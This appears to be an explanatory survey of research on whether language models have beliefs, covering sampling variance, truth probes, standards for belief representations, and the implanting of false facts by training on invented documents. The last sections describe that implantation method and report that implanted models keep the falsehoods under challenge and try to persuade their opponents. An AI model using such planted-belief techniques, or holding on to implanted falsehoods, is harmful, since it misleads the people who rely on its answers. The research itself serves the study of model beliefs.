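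Smolin and Wilder's branching test measures how much the conversation matters. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 a case, such as a patient's profile, and sampled five separate pieces of reasoning about it, without asking for a number. From each piece of reasoning they sampled five estimates of the probability of the event. They did this for 30 cases in each of three domains, which produced 750 estimates per model and domain. They then calculated

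intraclass correlation = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

A branch is the set of replies that continue the same piece of reasoning. Suppose the branch averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the estimates within each branch also have a standard deviation of 10 points. Both variances are then 100, so the correlation between estimates from the same branch is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the earlier reasoning made no difference to the estimates, and 1 if it determined them completely.

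The values were typically around 0.5, so the shared reasoning accounted for about half the variation in estimates for the same case. Probabilities stated in one branch usually still helped predict decisions in another, and vice versa. Smolin and Wilder take these results as evidence that conversations with the same model tend to have similar beliefs, but that these beliefs can diverge as the model reasons.

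Part of the clustering has a simpler explanation. If the reasoning already includes a remark that a player is behaving suspiciously, replies that follow it will tend to repeat that judgement, whether or not the model has formed a belief. The test also did not include the strongest models, and it used uncertain cases. For well-known facts, there would be almost no variation to divide between branches.

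### Frequencies as a poll

If each conversation is a separate believer, 70 yes answers in 100 runs are like the result of an opinion poll. When 70 of 100 people tell a pollster that a bridge is safe, it doesn't follow that any of them is 70% sure. All 100 might be certain, 70 that it is safe and 30 that it isn't. Each run might likewise reach a firm conclusion, and then none would have a credence of 0.7.

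The comparison suits long replies better than short ones. Before the first token, all 100 runs have the same parameters and context, so they are in the same state apart from small rounding differences. If the answer is that first token, the 70% comes from drawing 100 times from one distribution, not from differences of opinion among the runs. If the model first writes a long chain of thought, the runs diverge, and each has a different context by the time it answers. The frequency then reflects both the conclusions reached in the chains of thought and the randomness of the final draw.

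A poll's percentages can be informative even if they are no one's degree of belief, and majority voting over a model's sampled answers can work for the same reason. But runs of one model vary less than the people in a good poll. They share the same parameters, so an error the model learned in training can skew all of them. Adding more runs gives a more precise estimate of the frequency but doesn't correct that error.

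DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* reports experiments in which language models formed their first judgements by combining the views in their training texts. The combined views may be inconsistent even if every author is consistent, a problem that voting theorists call the discursive dilemma. The same can happen when sampled answers are combined by majority vote. Suppose three runs judge a legal case in which the defendant is liable if, and only if, the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. If one run accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second, then the majority accepts each condition but rejects liability.

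| | Contract valid | Contract broken | Defendant liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority voting can create a contradiction that no single run contains. In a contract case, for example, each run may be consistent, yet the majority answers to the separate questions may be that the contract was valid, that it was broken, and that the defendant is not liable. DebateLab@KIT found that such inconsistencies fell substantially after models were trained further on texts in which they had drawn out the consequences of their own judgements.

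Frequencies do not have this problem. In two-thirds of the example's runs the model answers that the contract was valid, in two-thirds that the defendant broke it, and in one-third that both are true. These numbers obey the rules of probability, as averages of coherent judgements always do. They would do so even if every run were completely certain of its verdict, so their coherence is no evidence that any single system has those degrees of belief.

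## Evidence of belief-like states inside the model

Varying answers could come from a stable internal state that a model reports unreliably, or from no such state at all. Representationalists need to know which, and they can't find out by tallying answers. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gives an example of what examining the internal state can add. Llama 3.2 3B had to count repetitions of a token, and the correct count was 10. It answered 14 to the original instruction, 10 to two rewordings and 8 to two others. The researchers then decoded the model's state at a late layer to find the highest-scoring number at that point. This number was 10 under both the original instruction and a "how many" wording that the model answered correctly, so the same internal count had led to two different answers.

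Under the two wordings that led the model to answer 8, the internal number was already 8, so the variation had arisen earlier. Under the last wording, the internal number was also 8, but the model answered 10. Either later layers changed the count or the decoding was unreliable, as it can be in all work of this kind.

### How researchers train and test a probe

To look for something closer to belief, researchers use probes. They write statements whose truth they know, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and run each one through the language model. They record the activations at the end of the statement, once the network has processed all of it. The probe receives the activations without the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

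p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. For example, if there are two activations, the weights are 1 and −0.5, and b = 0, then activations of 2 and 1 give p = 0.82, and activations of −1 and 1 give p = 0.18. The weights define a direction, and p rises as the activations move along it.

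A probe could score well by learning something about cities rather than about truth, so researchers have to test it on topics it wasn't trained on. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements on six topics, trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the procedure on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Their probes correctly classified 81–83% of the statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer, although they had seen none of these in training.

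They then tested the same kind of probe on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, since nearly all its correct verdicts would have become wrong. Adding the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

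### A search without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. It looks for a direction in the activations along which the two probabilities sum to 1, by minimising

L = (1/n) Σᵢ { [1 − p(xᵢ⁺) − p(xᵢ⁻)]² + min[p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)]² }

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities of a pair sum to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, prevents it. The total loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values however uncertain the language model is, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probe's outputs can't be the model's credences. At best,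 the outputs show which statements the model takes to be true.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80% and slightly better than that of the models' own answers. On GPT-J, the only model they tested that has the design chatbots use, accuracy was 62.1%.

In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests on LLaMA, the probe's loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, it gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect negation, which can minimize the loss because a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one has a loss of exactly zero. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations of the two groups so that their averages matched, but the rescaling didn't work in these tests. Levinstein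 and Herrmann accept that a better form of rescaling may exist.

### Properties that fit the same constraints

Their deeper objection is that no repair of this kind would isolate truth. For any property P that a sentence might have, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" could therefore satisfy the consistency condition as well as one that detected "true". To do so, it would have to detect a different property in each sentence of a pair, even though it applies the same formula to both. This could be possible because the activations evidently show which sentence contains the negation. In a set of familiar facts, everything true is also commonly believed, so the two properties would give the same results anyway.

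Labelled data have a similar problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and these also tend to be easy to verify, acceptable to assert and found in textbooks. Researchers can use popular misconceptions to distinguish truth from common belief, but it is much harder to distinguish truth from what scientists accept, because researchers rely on scientists for the labels.

The failure on negation has proved more tractable. Marks and Tegmark (2023) included negated statements and found directions that separated true from false, though the direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes later work by Bürger and colleagues that found two directions, one that separates true from false in general and one that reverses when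 a sentence is negated. Suppose a true affirmative sentence scores +1 on both, while a true negated one scores +1 on the first and −1 on the second, with the signs switched for false sentences. The two scores are identical for affirmative sentences, so training a probe only on those doesn't determine how much weight each direction gets. If the probe weights them equally, it separates affirmative sentences perfectly but gives every negated sentence a zero. If it gives more weight to the second, it classifies negated sentences backwards, which would explain accuracy below 50%.

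### Four standards for a belief-like state

A high score on one test is therefore not enough to call a state belief-like. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that such a state should meet, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly right about things the model has had ample opportunity to learn. An interpreter of an unknown language likewise starts with simple, observable facts, such as whether it is raining. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met this standard on affirmative facts. The Contrast-Consistent Search probes on LLaMA failed it, even though they satisfied their own coherence condition almost perfectly.

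*Coherence* requires the states for related sentences to be consistent. The method should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same verdict as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and the opposite verdict from its negation. It should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The probes that scored over 80% on plain facts but under 50% on their negations were badly incoherent. The probes in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) met the coherence standard, at least for simple rewordings. They still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the researchers put phrases such as "To be precise" in front of answers to unseen questions. They scored 0.926, where guessing scores 0.5.

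*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Probes trained on statements about animals and cities also work on scientific facts, which meets the requirement to a fair degree, but Marks and Tegmark found different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, which counts against it. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement. A model might represent truth differently for different subjects, but then researchers wouldn't know where to look for that representation on a new subject.

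*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. For example, a model might recommend a $50 record player over a $75 one because it is cheaper. If researchers push the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false and it then recommends the $75 one as the cheaper, the model was relying on that representation. Marks and Tegmark ran a test of this kind by altering activations along their truth direction and measuring the effect on the probability that the model would call a statement true.

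*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a test of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. A probe could recover the probability of each hidden state from the model's activations with high accuracy. But replacing those activations did not have the expected effect on the model's predictions, so the information was present in the network but did not guide them.

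### What each kind of inconsistent answer bears on

If a model changes its answer when a question is reworded, a probe of its internal state can help locate the fault. If the probe's reading changes with the answer, that counts against the state being coherent. If the reading stays the same, the state may be coherent, and the fault lies in how the model uses it, because something else determined the answer. The same reasoning applies when a model says yes to both a statement and its negation.

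Changing the numbers in a problem creates new propositions, so failures on the changed problem are relevant to accuracy. They are also relevant to uniformity if a state works for some kinds of problem and not others. When a model rejects an answer it has just given, the use criterion is in question, because information available for checking did not control the first answer. If the answer is the first token, variation between repeated samples is not directly relevant to any of the four criteria, because a probe would read the same state in every run.

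The standards leave open how to treat answers that a model withdraws under pressure. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether a model's beliefs should remain stable over a conversation, but they don't require it. They think it is less clear what consistency requires over time than at one moment, and methods for measuring consistency over time were undeveloped when they wrote.

### Truth probes and rewording

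Evidence is mixed on whether a model's internal states survive rewording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that representations of truth degraded after superficial changes in presentation, across several probing methods, model families and datasets. These representations were no more robust in models that usually answered correctly. The paper concludes that models judge truth largely by how closely a statement resembles their training text.

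*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a much steeper fall. Its "honesty direction", found in models trained on wrong answers, scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions and between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased ones. The paraphrased questions came from a set that the researchers had held out of training, and scores were about as low after a simple change of words as after translation into another language and back. A direction that failed on new questions of any kind would produce the same pattern, so rewording may not be the main cause.

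Results can depend on the model as well as the test. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) used three pairs of replies to ask whether statements were true: true or false, valid or invalid, and yes or no. The results hardly changed between pairs for Llama 3.1 but varied substantially for Gemma 2, especially in its earlier layers. Gemma's middle layers may therefore represent truth more abstractly than its early ones.

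If a probe fails after rewording, the model may still have a stable state. The probe may have learned a feature of one style of sentence instead of a better direction in the model's activations. Success is also easy to overrate when the rewording is slight. Adding "To be precise" to an answer changes it much less than putting a sentence in the passive voice.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They applied linear probes to the main stream of activations that runs through the layers and to single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did next, which supports use, and training the probes on varied data produced directions that agreed across subjects. Coherence was only moderate.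 The results were especially encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines mental states by the roles they play.

Reworded and contradictory answers bear most directly on the standard of coherence. A moderate result on coherence suggests that some of the inconsistency in models' answers reflects inconsistency inside the models, not just unreliable reporting.

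### Facts implanted by training

Researchers seldom know exactly how a model came to represent a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by implanting false facts and testing how deeply they became embedded. They used 24 claims of varying plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were false but conceivable recent events, or subtle technical errors such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The most implausible claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

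They compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B. One stated the false fact persuasively in the prompt, another edited the specific parameters associated with it, and the third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The tests went well beyond rewording and included tasks that didn't mention the false fact. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

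Prompted and document-trained models both applied the false facts widely, but edited models mostly did not. When a second model argued against the fact for four turns, prompted models often gave it up, while document-trained models usually kept it and tried to persuade their opponent. Telling document-trained models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense lowered their belief only slightly. Longer reasoning made a negligible difference in a separate test on Qwen3-32B. Slocum and colleagues left out replies whose position was unclear, so the rates cover only replies with a clear position.

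The least plausible facts were more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles Lewis's fragmented beliefs about Princeton more than a simple absence of belief.

A standard truth probe classified most false facts given in prompts as true and the facts they had replaced as false, even though the models often abandoned the prompted facts when challenged in debates. The probe may have detected what was true according to the prompt, which the model would not necessarily maintain. The model may also have had a real belief-like state that the debate then changed.

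In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false on all subjects but one. On the remaining subject, the probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all of the claims implanted by training on documents about events after the cutoff, and three of the five about conceivable earlier events. Detecting a falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes relied partly on how ordinary a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than normal web pages.

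Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the methods. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts. Each document began with a tag containing the fact, so that the model would learn to treat anything in the tag as known. They counted a reply as a success if it was consistent with the fact and didn't cite the prompt. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Under repeated objections, the model still gave up the facts more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

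They also decoded the middle layers into vocabulary and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared in the original model when the tag contained a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare as they were for true facts. This suggests that the trained model was not internally marking the fact as false, although the decoder had been fitted to the original model and could miss a marker that training had moved elsewhere.

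### Whether internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods are too fragile to establish beliefs unless researchers ground them in behaviour. Their main example is acceptance, a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. A builder who thinks a job will cost £10,000 may plan on £12,000 to be safe. She accepts the higher figure for planning but doesn't believe it. Acceptance guides action, applies to many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so it could meet most of the same standards as belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake.

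A probe that sorts sentences into true and false cannot tell these states apart. It would also have trouble recognising fragmented beliefs, which show up only when someone observes the same system in several situations. Friedman and Duede add that a probe finds only what researchers think to look for. For example, in a network trained on the board game Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Friedman and Duede recommend studying behaviour across many contexts, varying both the evidence and the practical stakes, alongside using tools that examine the model's internals.

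The best reply is that training can easily shape behaviour. In a further stage of their experiment, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for following the tagged fact and never naming the prompt as its source. Its behaviour then looked more like belief, but they had trained it on nearly the same measure they used to detect belief, and they warn that this makes the behavioural results harder to trust. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell such a model from one that takes the fact to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein add that offering a model money for accurate forecasts is no use, because it can't receive payment and may not want any, but researchers can read and alter every number inside it, which nobody can do with a person. Their argument also rests partly on how little models do, and that part has weakened since 2024 because models that write and test software now give researchers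 far more behaviour to study.

The reply doesn't refute Friedman and Duede, who want to keep internal tools, and the results on implanted facts support both sides. Prompted facts passed a standard probe, but debate exposed their weakness. The standard of use also already requires behavioural evidence, because altering a state is informative only if someone measures what the model then does. Probing could also help distinguish belief from acceptance. Researchers could raise the stakes of a decision while holding the evidence fixed, then change the evidence while holding the stakes fixed, and record the same internal state each time. A state that changed only with the evidence would look like belief, while one that changed with the stakes would look like acceptance. Friedman and Duede consider designing the data for such a test a research task in itself.
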